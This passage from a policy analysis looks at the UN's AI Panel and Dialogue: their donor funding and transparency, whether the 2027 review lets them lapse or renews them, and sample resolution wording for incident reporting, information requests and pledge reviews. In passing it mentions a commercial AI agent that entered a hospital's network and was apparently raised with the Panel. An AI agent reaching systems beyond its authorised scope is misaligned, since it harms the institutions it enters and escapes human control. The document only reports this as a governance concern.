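When the UN cuts posts or leaves them empty, its agencies have fewer people to lend to the Panel and the Dialogue. Both then depend more on donors and their preferences. A donor may be willing to fund a conference on AI and farming but not an office that puts difficult questions to governments.

Paragraph 11 calls for voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". The Panel publishes only its donors' names, and it is debatable whether that meets this standard. Governments could settle this in 2027 by asking for the amount, purpose and any conditions of each contribution.

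If the bodies begin to examine conduct, they will need stricter funding rules. An AI company should not pay for the staff who review its promises, and neither should a foundation with a large stake in that company. Governments could fund this work from the UN's regular budget or through a common fund whose donors do not choose what it supports. The regular budget is more independent, but missed payments by member states affect it more directly.

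### Three possible outcomes

#### The bodies lapse

Governments are unlikely to vote to abolish the Panel and the Dialogue, since only two countries voted against the Panel's members and none has a veto in the General Assembly. The two bodies could more easily lapse through neglect. Governments could spend the review arguing about data, internet governance and development finance, leave the paragraph on AI institutions until the last night of negotiations, and then drop it to get agreement on the rest.

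The Dialogue would then probably stop after New York. The Panel's members could continue to publish until February 2029 if they had staff, and their Co-Chairs could still brief the Assembly. Scientists would keep writing the International AI Safety Report, and AI safety institutes would keep testing models. Switzerland is also due to host an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The many countries that belong to none of the smaller groups would lose the most, because they would have no regular meeting where they could question the governments and companies that build AI.

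#### Renewal without changes

Renewing both mandates as they stand would be the simplest choice. Governments would need to agree on only a short paragraph, and each could tell its public that it had protected the parts it liked. The Panel could continue to examine incidents on its own initiative, as it did in September 2026, and would have more time to improve its rules on conflicts of interest.

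But if governments renewed the mandates on their present terms, the third Dialogue would have less to do than the second, because its Co-Chairs would go back to choosing topics and writing a summary. Governments could avoid this by making the instruction to seek common understandings permanent. They could also set a date for the next decision on the mandates, so that supporters of a larger role would know when to try again.

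The Panel would also need new members. The first selection took about four and a half months from the call for candidates to the appointments. To avoid a gap in February 2029, the Secretary-General would have to open the next call by about September 2028, or earlier if governments wanted time to examine the candidates' interests.

#### Renewal with added functions

Costa Rica, which co-facilitated the negotiations on the resolution, told the Assembly in June that it saw the two bodies as "the beginning of a structured, flexible, and evolving conversation". Governments that share this view could add functions in the review's final text or in a separate resolution. The wording in this table is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.

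| Function | Possible wording | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving incident reports | *Invites states and developers to report serious AI incidents to the secretariat in a common format, and requests the Panel to analyse the reports each year* | The Panel could use first-hand reports as well as existing research |
| Requesting information | *Authorises the Panel's Co-Chairs to send written questions to governments and developers, and calls on them to reply within 60 days* | Everyone could see who had declined to answer |
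| Hearing states' concerns | *Requests the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, when a state raises a concern about an AI system, to arrange consultations with the state where its developer is based* | A state with a concern would have a place to take it at any time of year |
| Reviewing pledges | *Invites states and developers to register pledges with a measurable aim and a date, and decides that independent reviewers will report on them to each Dialogue* | The Dialogue would have promises to compare with conduct |

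Incident reports would probably meet the least resistance. Bengio and Altman both asked the Security Council for shared reporting, and several governments did the same in Geneva. The wording would have to protect people from premature disclosure, since a public report about an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. According to Xinhua, Altman also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities. Those channels could carry urgent warnings, and the UN could receive a fuller report after the flaw is repaired.

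The main gain from the power to request information would be political, because the Assembly could not compel a reply and the Panel can already invite a company to comment. If the Assembly had called on governments to help, a ministry would find it harder to treat a letter from the Panel as a private inquiry. The Co-Chairs could send each question to the developer and its home government at the same time, so that neither could claim to be waiting for the other.

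The Dialogue would need Co-Chairs who are available all year to hear concerns. If a government had wanted to raise OpenAI's agents through the Dialogue in the week of the Panel's brief, there would have been no Co-Chairs to approach, because one pair had finished and the next had not yet been chosen. Overlapping two-year terms would solve this.

Because of the limit to non-military AI, a government could avoid answering questions about a system by saying that it had a military use. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that consultations cover the civilian use of any system, even one that armed forces also use. The Co-Chairs could then leave out questions about weapons and still ask why a commercial agent had entered a hospital's network.

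A review of pledges could win support from governments that care most about development if it covered pledges of help. For example, a rich country might pledge to train 500 AI testers in Africa by 2029, and a developer might pledge to check its chatbot's safeguards in 20 languages. The reviewers would ask the country and the developer for evidence and publish what they found. A country that expects little from frontier safety tests would still gain from a public record of who had delivered the training. In June, India asked the Panel to give equal attention to opportunities and risks, which suggests how much this balance would matter.

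The four functions do not have to start at the same time or be given to the same people. The Panel's scientists could analyse incidents, while the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, who are diplomats, could handle disputes between governments. A separate group of reviewers could assess the pledges.

New functions would also need a budget. Under the Assembly's rules, members must see a cost estimate before they vote on a resolution that requires spending, and budget questions need a two-thirds majority. Governments normally settle the following year's budget in December. A government that wants a small permanent office to open in 2028 would therefore do well to circulate its draft resolution around the May Dialogue, so that UN officials can estimate the cost over the summer and the Assembly can vote on the funding before the end of 2027.
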